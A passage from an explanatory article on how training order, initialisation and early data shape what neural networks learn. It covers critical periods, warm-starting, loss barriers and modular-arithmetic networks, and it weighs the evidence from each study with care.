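The networks' behaviour had not converged completely either. After 10,000 common updates, they gave different answers for 2.74% of images, which is close to the largest disagreement possible at their level of accuracy. Two networks can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong. Their error rates averaged 1.40% and 1.52%, so they could disagree on at most 2.91% of images. If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the paired networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

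### A clue about units that stop learning

Mutlu also investigated why the difference lasts. The main networks use ReLU, a function that sets a unit's output to zero whenever its input is negative. While the output is zero, training cannot adjust the weights leading into that unit. A unit whose output is zero for every image stops learning, which could preserve an early difference. LeakyReLU avoids this by letting through a small fraction of a negative input.

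With the same learning rate for both activation functions, the history scores were almost equal after 10,000 common updates (0.130 for ReLU and 0.131 for LeakyReLU). By 50,000 updates, the score had risen to 0.155 for ReLU and fallen to 0.115 for LeakyReLU. LeakyReLU had the lower score in all five pairs, and the LeakyReLU networks disagreed on 1.4% of images, compared with 2.6% for the ReLU networks.

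Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. The main test gave a p-value of .097, and the rank test Mutlu also used can't give one below .0625 with five pairs, even if all five differences are in the same direction. Units that stop learning also can't be the only source of order effects in networks, because Lampinen and colleagues used a leaky function in the networks that read bits. LeakyReLU might also reduce differences between any two training runs, even runs that followed the same order.

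### The comparison that is missing

The same uncertainty affects Mutlu's main result. Every pair of networks in the paper learned the tasks in opposite orders. The paper has no baseline pairs that learned them in the same order and differed only in their seed or in a tiny random change to one network's weights, so we can't tell from the history score how much of the difference comes from the order of the digits.

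Kwok and colleagues found that training can be chaotic enough for a very small early disturbance to leave networks with different representations. Swapping the digits changes the first update, so the networks would probably have diverged even if the order of the digits had no particular effect. Order would add almost nothing to Mutlu's 0.139 if same-order pairs also scored about 0.13, but it would probably account for most of it if they scored 0.03.

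The persistence of the difference does not settle the question either, because two networks that ended up in different valleys of the loss surface by chance may well stay there through 50,000 updates. Mutlu lists several limitations, including the simple data and the small network, but not this one. Addressing it would take only one more training run for each of the 20 seeds, in the original order with a single weight slightly changed.

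Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, ran this kind of control for other sources of randomness. They trained an image network 100 times for each source on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Pairs of networks with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images, and pairs that differed only in how the data was shuffled disagreed on 10.6%. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent also produced 10.6% disagreement. CKA was broadly similar for all the ordinary sources of randomness they compared. The shuffling result alone therefore doesn't show that data order has a large effect of its own, because almost any change would have produced about as much disagreement.

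How large would the baseline be for Mutlu's networks? Other experiments give only rough guides, and they point in different directions:

- **Similarity between seeds:** In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds had a CKA as low as 0.89. On Mutlu's scale that would be 0.11, not far below 0.139. But it was the lowest value, so most pairs were more alike, and the networks and tasks were different.
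- **Disagreement on digits:** Summers and Dinneen also trained small networks on MNIST. Pairs disagreed on 0.30% of images after the tiny change to one weight and on 0.56% when every source of randomness varied. Their networks were about 99.1% accurate, so disagreement could have reached about 1.7%. These pairs mostly made the same mistakes, whereas Mutlu's made different ones.

The second comparison suggests that reversing the order of the digits has a larger effect than an ordinary random disturbance. It doesn't establish this, because Mutlu's networks were less accurate and trained under different settings. If their mistakes shifted from one update to the next, even two runs in the same order might have misclassified different images.

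The best evidence of a systematic effect in Mutlu's own data comes from the probes with 50 labelled images per digit. When Mutlu repeated this test with five sets of starting weights for the probes, the networks that had learned 0–4 first did better in 15 of the 20 pairs, by an average of 0.50 percentage points (p = .011). Chaotic divergence should favour each order about equally often. The differences with 25, 100 and 500 images per digit were in the same direction but not statistically significant, so the result needs repeating.

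Mutlu's experiment still supports the claim in its title. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can keep different representations through a long period of identical training, whether the difference came from the order of the digits or from chance. The further claim that this difference is a lasting trace of training history can't be established without the missing baseline.

### Reading the history back out

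If a network's training history leaves a systematic trace, it should be possible to work out that history from the network's final state. Ger and Barak (2026) tested this in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, using a simplified model of recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. They trained ten pairs of networks, and the two networks in each pair started from the same state. One learned to remember the most recent of a series of pulses, and the other learned to add up a signal over time. Both then learned the same third task.

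A simple classifier could identify which task a network had learned first from properties of its final weights. Once the researchers added a little noise, it could do so only from properties that had no effect on the network's output. This is better evidence that a network's history leaves a systematic trace in its weights than a distance between two networks, because the classifier had to recognise the same history in networks it had not trained on. But each network in a pair learned only one of the two early tasks, so the two differed in what they learned as well as when.

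Properties of a network that don't affect its output can still affect its later learning. Ger and Barak built two networks that produced identical outputs, even when the input was noisy, but had different hidden properties. When both started learning a new task, only one stalled for a while.

Earlier training does not always have a lasting effect. Ger and Barak also trained a linear network, whose units add up their weighted inputs, on one task, then another, then the first again. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, both the visible and the hidden properties returned to exactly what they had been after the first task. A mathematical quantity that stays constant during this kind of training forces the network back to the same solution. That quantity no longer stayed constant when they added noise to the training targets or used Adam, a popular optimiser. Whether early differences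 disappear can therefore depend on the training method as well as the data.

A language model's activations can also systematically reflect the order in which it was trained on different material. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model further in six stages. In all four runs shown, the model's average activations for material from each stage lay along a line in the order of training.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, propose making such measurements routine. Under their protocol, researchers would compare runs that share a seed and differ in one thing, such as the order of two stretches of data or whether the optimiser's memory was reset. This would help separate the effect of data order from the other ways earlier training affects later training.

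Larger networks would need a new baseline measurement. When Summers and Dinneen made their CIFAR-10 network eight times wider, disagreement between runs fell from 10.7% to 3.8%, perhaps partly because wider networks make fewer mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues found that width had little effect on the gap between easy and hard features, while greater depth tended to enlarge it. Chaotic and systematic differences between networks may therefore change differently with size, and a history score from a small digit classifier is a poor guide to either in a large model.

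## How early in training the outcome is settled

The networks that learned their digits in opposite orders still differed after 128 passes through the same data. If differences can last that long, it matters how early they arise and how late further training can still correct them. Researchers have tested this by giving networks poor or partial data at first, and by disturbing the weights at different points in training.

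### Blurred images first

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) based the experiment in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* on childhood cataracts. They first trained a convolutional network on blurred versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, made by shrinking each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained it on the original images for 160 epochs (passes through the training data). They trained a control network only on the original images, also for 160 epochs.

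Blurring the training images for a short period did little lasting harm. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks ended up much worse than the control, with up to three times as many errors. They had seen just as many sharp images as the control, so they weren't short of good data, and the harm from the early blur was locked in, at least over 160 epochs.

In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none later. This comes closer to testing the effect of order, because only the timing of the blur changed.

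The networks were taking smaller steps by the time the images became sharp, which is the simplest explanation for the critical period but probably not the whole one. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, fell by 3% per epoch, so by epoch 100 it was about a twentieth of its starting value. But Achille and colleagues found a critical period even with a constant learning rate, although it lasted longer. They also found one in a ResNet and in networks trained with Adam.

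Networks that began training on upside-down images or shuffled category labels recovered once training switched to correct ones. Even images of random noise did less harm than blurred ones. A network can wrongly learn from blurred photographs that images have no fine detail, but it learns nothing about photographs from noise. Upside-down photographs still contain edges and textures, so most of what a network learns from them remains useful.

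To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers estimated the Fisher information of each layer's weights:

Fisher information (trace) = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

Here p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to label y for image x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the layer's weights. The average is over images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A high value means small changes to those weights would greatly change the output.

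In a network trained normally, Fisher information was highest in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, it was highest nearer the output, and it stayed that way when the images became sharp. If the blur ended sooner, the middle layers partly recovered their role. This suggests that the networks trained on blurred images had learned a different way of doing the task, though Fisher information shows only which weights matter, not what features they compute.

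### When a blurred start seems to help

Newborns see poorly, but children who gain sight through late cataract surgery start with much sharper vision. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, suggested that this sharper start might explain the children's later trouble with faces. Blurry early vision would force the brain to combine information over larger areas, which should help it take in a whole face.

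Researchers tested whether starting with blurred images helps a convolutional network learn to recognise faces. They trained one version on blurred images and then sharp ones, another in the reverse order, and a third on sharp images only. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), the version that started with blurred images did best. Its units responded to larger areas of the image, and they continued to do so after the images became sharp.

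This result seems to contradict the finding that early blur does lasting harm because the two experiments scored the networks differently. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (Katzhendler and Weinshall, 2019) repeated the face experiment with 250 epochs of blurred images followed by 250 of sharp ones. On sharp test images, the network that started with blurred images did worse than one trained only on sharp images. It did better only when the score also included blurred test images, which the other network was not trained on.

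Katzhendler and Weinshall also trained a network on a mixture of blurred and sharp images from the beginning, and it outperformed the blurred-start network at every level of blur. They then found that a network trained for 500 epochs on the mixture did better than one trained for 250 epochs on blurred images followed by the same 500 epochs on the mixture. They ran each condition only three times, but the result agrees with what Achille and colleagues found.

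The larger areas didn't help with other tasks either. When Katzhendler and Weinshall trained new classifiers on the networks' features, the features from the sharp-only network worked better for unfamiliar faces and indoor scenes.

Training a network on blurred images first can make it better at handling blur, but this benefit often fades. *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence* reports that networks trained on gradually sharper faces continued to handle blur well, while networks trained the same way on objects did not. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* describes an earlier study in which the benefits lasted only if the training data continued to include some blurred images.

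Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, also found that their networks became much worse at blurred images soon after the switch to sharp ones, so they kept some blur in the later training. On CIFAR-10 they used only blurred images for the first 40 of 200 epochs, and their formula for the remaining epochs blurs about 20% of the images. This reduced errors on images degraded by effects such as noise and fog by up to 8.3%, but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

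Raj and Gandhi argue that long deprivation harms a network while a brief blurry period makes it more robust. Their blurry period of 40 epochs is consistent with this, since it is at the lower end of the range in which Achille and colleagues began to see severe damage. But training continued to include blurred images after that period, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the early blur.

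### A head start that hurts

Training a network first on misleading data, such as blurred images, can harm it. Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* that starting with good data can harm it too. Networks trained on a random half of a dataset until they stopped improving, and then on the whole dataset, performed worse than networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights.

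| Data and model | Accuracy after a fresh start | Accuracy after a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), ResNet, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, ResNet, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

These accuracies are for new images. Both kinds of network fitted their training data equally well, so the training error didn't reveal the problem. Logistic regression hardly suffered, which makes sense because its loss surface has a single valley, so the starting point shouldn't affect where training ends. For the ResNet, even a few epochs on half the data were enough to lower its accuracy.

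Higher learning rates could close the gap, but the warm-started networks then took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little relation to their starting weights.

Ash and Adams think part of the trouble is that a trained network is already confident about the old examples. These produce small gradients, while the new ones produce large gradients, so the two halves of the data pull on the weights very unequally. Their remedy is to shrink every weight and add a little random noise before the next round of training:

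new weight = λ × old weight + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

In a simple ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying every weight by a factor λ below 1 makes the network less confident without changing which answer gets the highest score. Suppose a three-layer network gives two categories scores of 5 and 0, which means it assigns the first a probability of 99.3%. If λ is 0.6, the scores are multiplied by 0.6³ and become 1.08 and 0, so the probability falls to 75%. The old examples then produce larger gradients again.

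When new images arrived 1,000 at a time, networks treated this way with λ = 0.6 trained much faster than networks trained from scratch and were just as accurate. Because the remedy keeps most of what the network has learned, the first half of the data had probably left the weights in a state that hindered further learning, rather than teaching the network false concepts. Similarly, Ger and Barak's two networks gave identical outputs but learned a new task at different speeds.

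Ash and Adams found that training first on a different dataset often helped when the second dataset was small, so the experiment doesn't show that all early training is harmful. They also used plain training methods without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the images, and their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were low.

### One changed weight

The early phase lasts long enough for a network to learn something from bad or partial data. Even a change to a single weight can make two copies of a network diverge if it comes early enough, but Kwok and colleagues found that the most sensitive period is extremely short. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the same disturbance had a much smaller effect if it came 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about a tenth the size of the network's starting weights, made a clear difference.

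To decide whether two copies had reached different solutions, they measured the loss barrier. Imagine moving in a straight line from one network's weights θ to the other's, θ′, and checking the loss along the way:

barrier = largest value of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [αL(θ) + (1 − α)L(θ′)], for α between 0 and 1

where L is the loss. If the barrier is zero, the two networks are usually taken to lie in the same valley of the loss surface. If it is high, averaging their weights gives a network that works badly.

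Two networks can compute the same function even if there is a high barrier between them. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two ReLU units. The first unit multiplies the input x by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1, so the network computes |x|. Another network has the same two units in the opposite order and also computes |x|. Halfway between the two networks, both weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x. This creates a barrier, which disappears if we swap the units in one of the networks.

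Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to reorder the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible. This didn't lower the barriers. A better algorithm might, but this one does lower barriers somewhat between networks with different random starts, so its failure here suggests that the copies really had learned to do the task differently. Their representations also differed according to a version of CKA, which ignores the order of neurons. Combining two copies' answers tended to improve accuracy more when their representations were less alike, as we would expect if they made different mistakes.

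The barrier measures loss only along the straight line between two networks. Other studies suggest that curved paths of low loss may connect most or even all solutions. Two networks "in different valleys" may therefore be less isolated than the phrase implies.

No setting the researchers tried made the first steps of training completely stable. Networks diverged less when they were wider and shallower or when their learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but combining these changes still left some barrier.

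Networks already trained on another task were far more stable, often by orders of magnitude. So two models that start from the same pretrained network may end up alike because of their shared pretraining, not because the new task has only one good solution.

More pretraining didn't always bring more stability. Kwok and colleagues took copies of the language model BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and trained them on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the copies with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a newer language model, less stable during later training on maths problems. The researchers suspect that the models had become too closely fitted to their original data, but they didn't test this.

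"Early" can therefore mean the first few steps, which can decide which valley a network reaches, or tens of epochs, during which a network can still recover from training on blurred images. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) look for the end of the critical period by tracking how fast the weights turn away from their starting direction. Once this slows below a set rate, they stop using compute-heavy methods such as adding altered copies of the training images. This cut training time by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that these methods help mainly early in training.

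### When the starting weights stop mattering

Some traces of a network's starting point disappear. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of a ResNet's random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 times the usual size. They trained ten networks at each scale on CIFAR-10 and compared the average accuracy on new images. If the starting scale no longer matters after training, the averages should be about the same.

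With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, they were very different. Accuracy ranged from about 85% for the smallest starting weights to 59% for the largest, although all these networks fitted at least 99.5% of their training examples. Extending the training from 300 epochs to 5,000 made almost no difference. Changing the method did, as these results for batches of 128 images show:

| Training method | Accuracy gap between the best and worst starting scales |
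|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 points |
| A well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 points |

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, and it gives the clearest picture of how a starting point can fade. If the learning rate is η and the strength of the decay is λ, each step multiplies a weight by (1 − ηλ) before adding the push from the data. The share of the starting value that remains after many steps is about

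exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates over all steps)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, decay alone shrinks the initial weights to 37% of their original size after 20,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, the same shrinkage would take 2 million steps. This calculation leaves out the gradient updates from the data, which also depend on where the network started, but it shows why the number of epochs is a poor guide to how much of the initialization remains.

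Choosing examples at random also helps to erase the starting scale. The researchers estimate that this effect grows with the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size. A learning rate ten times higher would therefore make it a hundred times stronger at each step, and larger batches would weaken it. Their results broadly follow this pattern. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the gap was 9.7 points for batches of 16 and 23.8 for batches of 128.

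This may help explain the warm-start results, since Ash and Adams mostly used a learning rate of 0.001 and could close the gap by raising it. But a method that erases the starting scale doesn't necessarily erase all the effects of early training. Achille and colleagues used weight decay in their main experiments, and the damage from blur persisted.

The study also tested only the scale of the starting weights and measured only accuracy. Networks that start from different random values of the same scale could all reach 94% and still represent images differently.

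### Different concepts or different coordinates

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the seed for their starting weights. All ten were between 84.4% and 85.9% accurate. They then showed each network 1,000 images and, at each layer, measured the distance between its representations of every pair of images, which gives 499,500 distances per layer.

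These distances were largely the same across networks in the first layer, but in the last layer the networks shared only 44% of the variance, about as much as networks trained on separate images of the same ten categories. Networks of a second design shared 71%. The differences also grew as the networks got better at the task. This counts somewhat against the idea that learners become more alike as they become more capable, though these were small networks trained on a single task.

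Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole representation leaves all these distances unchanged, so the networks differ in more than their coordinates. But, like the colour-and-shape networks, two networks could share only 44% of the variance and still contain all the same facts.

The networks disagreed more about how images within a category relate to each other than about how the categories do. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activity for each category and compared the distances between these averages, the networks shared 88% of the variance. Averages of randomly chosen images agreed less, so averaging alone doesn't explain the agreement. The networks might agree that cats are more like dogs than trucks, but disagree about which two photographs of cats are most alike. Training rewarded them for separating cats from everything else, but did little to constrain how they arranged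 the cats.

The seed seems to have had little effect on the main categories but a larger one on the finer distinctions within them. That could matter if the networks later had to learn breeds of cat, because they would start out grouping cats differently.

Early deprivation can leave information out of a representation, not just rearrange it. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes networks that receive two views of the same image through separate pathways, with one view blurred early in training. After a long enough period of blur, the researchers could no longer decode information from the neglected pathway. No change of coordinates can restore missing information, so the failure to converge is in what information the network represents. The extra errors that Achille and colleagues found can't be explained by a change of coordinates either,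 since reordering or rotating a representation doesn't make a network less accurate.

Other differences are harder to classify. Shrinking all the weights of a simple ReLU network can improve what the network learns from the next batch of data, even though the shrinking looks like a mere change of coordinates.

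## Networks that learn modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic is simple enough that researchers can work out how a trained network gets its answers. They can then see which parts of the solution all networks share and which depend on chance or on the order of training. With photographs, nobody has a full list of the ways a network could sort them, so it is hard to say how fundamental the difference is between two networks that organize cat photographs differently.

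### Adding on a clock

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks do this with p = 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

On a clock face, each hour adds 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the angle for 1. Adding the angles also works if each hour adds 150°. If we subtract full turns, 10 is then at 60° and 3 is at 90°, and their sum is 150°, again the angle for 1. The frequency is the number of times the full set of numbers goes round the circle, which is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second.

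Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, explain how a network can use this method. It learns a table of coordinates that places each number a on a circle at some frequency k:

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

It then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is highest when c is correct. For 10 + 3 on the clock, some of the scores are:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
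|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

With either frequency alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.87. With both, the scores are 2 and 1. A second frequency helps more when p is large. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used frequencies 3, 17 and 44 for p = 59. By the formula above, the best wrong answer would score 0.994 against 1 at any single frequency, but 1.94 against 3 with all three added.

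There are 29 different frequencies for p = 59, since k and 59 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions. There are 3,654 ways to choose three of them, and every choice gives the right answers.

### One family of solutions

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether networks that learn the same task always learn the same solution. They tested this on modular addition and other group operations. A group is a set of actions, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, in which doing one action after another always has the same effect as a single action in the set. In the card example, the network takes two shuffles as input and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order.

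The researchers trained plain layered networks and transformers, the design behind language models, on seven groups with four seeds each. They concluded that all the networks used the same general method. A network turns each action into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer whose matrix best fits the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so this is the clock method again. Other groups have several suitable sets of matrices, just as modular addition has several frequencies.

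The sets a network learned, their number and the order in which they appeared all depended on the seed. In 50 runs on the five-card shuffles, most networks learned two sets but some learned more. The choice wasn't completely random, since one of the six available sets never appeared and the networks consistently learned the simplest set early. The simplest set records only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Chughtai and colleagues called their results evidence for "weak universality", meaning shared principles, and against "strong universality", meaning the same features in every network.

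Stander and colleagues (2024) disputed Chughtai and colleagues' account of the method. They trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions and concluded that the networks sort the actions into classes instead of multiplying matrices. But the variation Chughtai and colleagues found between seeds was visible in the networks' outputs alone, so that finding doesn't depend on how the networks compute their answers.

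### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks seemed to do modular addition by averaging the two points, rather than by adding their angles as in the clock method. They called averaging the pizza method, because the averages lie inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza. The clock method is awkward for a network built from ReLU units, because adding angles requires multiplying coordinates.

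On a clock face, 12 and 1 add up to 1, and so do 10 and 3. The midpoints of all such pairs lie on the same line through the centre, at 15°, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A pizza network needs several frequencies because numbers that are opposite at one frequency may be close at another. When the researchers left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

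The design of the network largely determined which method it learned. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to weight one input according to another, which gives them a way to multiply. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock method, and those with weak or no attention tended to learn the pizza method. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock method.

Two later papers argue that these differences are more superficial than they appear. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of units that share a frequency, including groups in networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, the inputs to these units formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. They conclude that the pure clock method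 doesn't occur naturally.

But a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their coordinates first, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. The torus keeps the two numbers separate, so it preserves their order. The disc loses that information because 10 + 3 and 3 + 10 land on the same point.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a single description that covers all these networks. It builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

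A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but frequencies can serve a similar purpose approximately. At frequency 17, numbers that are 7 apart are neighbours on the circle, because 7 × 17 is 119, one more than two full turns of 59. At frequency 3, numbers that are 20 apart are neighbours. Each unit responds to a cluster of neighbours at its own frequency, and the answer is the number that fits the clusters at every frequency.

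McCracken and colleagues prove that a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough. By their formula, five frequencies for p = 59, or nine for p = 9,973, give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. They tested the description on networks with one to four layers and many settings. In the plain layered networks, they replaced the units with the waves the theory predicts, and the networks still got every answer right.

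This is good evidence that the networks share a method, but partly because the method is described so generally. The description doesn't specify which frequencies a network uses or how it combines them, so it fits both clock and pizza networks. The extension to other groups is still a conjecture, based mainly on Stander and colleagues' results for shuffles. McCracken and colleagues didn't test the groups in between.

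It is also unclear how many networks arrange the numbers on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across many studies, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed their test for circles, and 6–12% of the deeper ones did. Some had arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The networks that failed did not necessarily use a different method, because the test was strict enough to reject an embedding table that blended two frequencies in the same direction.

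### Comparing two members of the family

Suppose one network stores the numbers from 0 to 58 on a circle at frequency 3, and another at frequency 17. A linear probe could identify every number from either representation, because a straight line can separate any point on a circle from the others. But the CKA between the two representations is exactly 0, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. If each network used three frequencies at equal strength and they shared one, CKA would be 0.33.

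The two circles nevertheless differ only in how the numbers are labelled. Multiplying every number by 45 (mod 59) turns the frequency-3 circle into the frequency-17 circle, and sums stay correct because 45a + 45b = 45(a + b). The networks have learned the same method and the same facts, but their representations have nothing in common by the standard measure. Whether they have converged therefore depends on whether we compare the family of solutions or individual solutions.

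This symmetry also explains why the choice of frequency can be accidental. When p is prime, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, so the choice must depend on something else. When p has factors, the symmetry is incomplete, and McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained with p = 66 were more likely to learn frequencies that divide 66 exactly.

In ordinary training, the starting weights seem to determine which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the frequencies compete within each unit of a simple network. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights grows fastest and takes over. But a network with enough units may learn every frequency. With p = 23 and 512 units, He and colleagues' network learned all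 11. Two such networks could have the same overall set of frequencies even if different units carry them.

### Letting the order choose the frequency

LeDoux found that the order of the training examples can override the starting weights. Four small transformers with the same starting weights trained on addition modulo 9,973. They saw the same 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, in different orders.

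| Order of the training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs | Epochs of training |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after dividing by 99 | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Guessing would give 0.01% accuracy. The network that saw its training pairs in a new order every epoch, as is usual, memorised them all but could answer hardly any others.

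In the first row, the training order goes through the numbers in steps of 99 (0, 99, 198 and so on), then starts again from 1. The strongest frequency in that network's table of numbers was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. At this frequency, adding 99 to a number moves it almost exactly once round the circle, so numbers next to each other in the training order are within a degree of each other on the circle.

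LeDoux repeated this with six seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the choice of training pairs, and 101 was the strongest frequency every time. One network stalled at 20–25% accuracy but still learned the same frequency. Short runs with steps of 50 and 150 gave frequencies of 199 and 66, as the same calculation predicts. This is strong evidence of systematic path dependence, because LeDoux could predict from the order which member of the family a network would learn.

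The first frequency may also have influenced later ones. In the main run, 101 was the strongest frequency by epoch 3, and then 202, 404 and 808 emerged in turn, each double the last. This looks like bootstrapping, but LeDoux didn't remove the first frequency to see whether the others would still appear.

### Why a repeated order might matter

LeDoux's explanation relies on the same effect as Sweeney's formula, in which a step on one batch changes the gradient for the next when the loss is curved. These changes can add up if the batches repeat in the same order every epoch, but they point in different directions and largely cancel if the order keeps changing. Over 10,000 steps, equal-sized changes in the same direction add up to 10,000 times the size of one change, while changes in random directions typically add up to only about 100 times that size.

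To measure the effect of order, LeDoux compared the average gradient over an epoch with the average from three reshuffled epochs that started from the same weights. The part attributed to order made up 83–89% of the gradient under all four orders, including ordinary shuffling, so its size can't explain why some networks succeeded. LeDoux's explanation is that this part was consistent and useful in the two successful networks. When the pairs were sorted by answer, it was consistent but harmful, because each batch covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers and the next batch covered different ones.

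These measurements don't establish that the change from one batch to the next caused the network to learn frequency 101. A fixed order also determines which examples share a batch. With steps of 99, a batch of 256 pairs contains only about eight or nine different first numbers, most of them 99 apart. The batches themselves might favour frequency 101, whatever order they come in. Keeping the same batches and shuffling their order every epoch could test this, but LeDoux leaves it to future work.

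### How far the result might extend

LeDoux, a self-funded researcher working alone, tested one task and ran ordinary shuffling with only one seed at p = 9,973. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.30% and 99.5%, especially since all six networks with a repeated random order also succeeded. Shuffling might have worked eventually, since networks on such tasks often generalise long after memorising their training data. However, LeDoux notes that with small primes, networks usually need about 25–35% of all pairs to generalise.

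With more data, order mattered much less. At p = 97, with 26.5% of the pairs for training, LeDoux's networks generalised with ordinary shuffling and with both fixed orders. Averaged over five seeds, training in a fixed order took between 9% and 32% fewer epochs than shuffling, depending on the settings. Order may decide whether a network generalises only when the examples alone are not enough.

Modular addition is also an unusually favourable task for this effect. Networks solve it using wave-like patterns, and any fixed order of the numbers contains some such pattern that a network could use. A fixed order of photographs has no such connection to the features that identify a cat. LeDoux points to earlier work in which choosing the order sped up training on photographs and text, but faster training doesn't show that the order determined which features the networks learned.

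The results from the repeated random order are weaker evidence that order determines the frequency. In the main run, the strongest frequency was 2,205 by epoch 7, but 3,234 had overtaken it by the end. LeDoux attributes these frequencies to patterns in that order. However, the seed set both the order and the starting weights, so either could have produced them. Training several networks from different starting weights in the same random order would separate the two effects.

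Each network also kept its own order until training ended, with no final phase common to all of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether frequency 101 would persist through a long period of ordinary shuffling. It might, because once a network answers correctly, training puts little pressure on it to change frequency. That would be lock-in of the individual solution, even though the network had learned the same general method as the others.

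## The order of data in language-model training

LeDoux's small networks learned modular addition from 0.3% of the possible pairs when the examples came in a fixed order. Language models have far more data, and their developers mostly try to stop its order from mattering. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text, and it usually sees each document only once. A curriculum might put short sentences before long ones, or poor text before good. Developers instead shuffle the text, though many now save their best material for the end. They also lower the learning rate as training goes on, so the last updates to the model are far smaller than the early ones.

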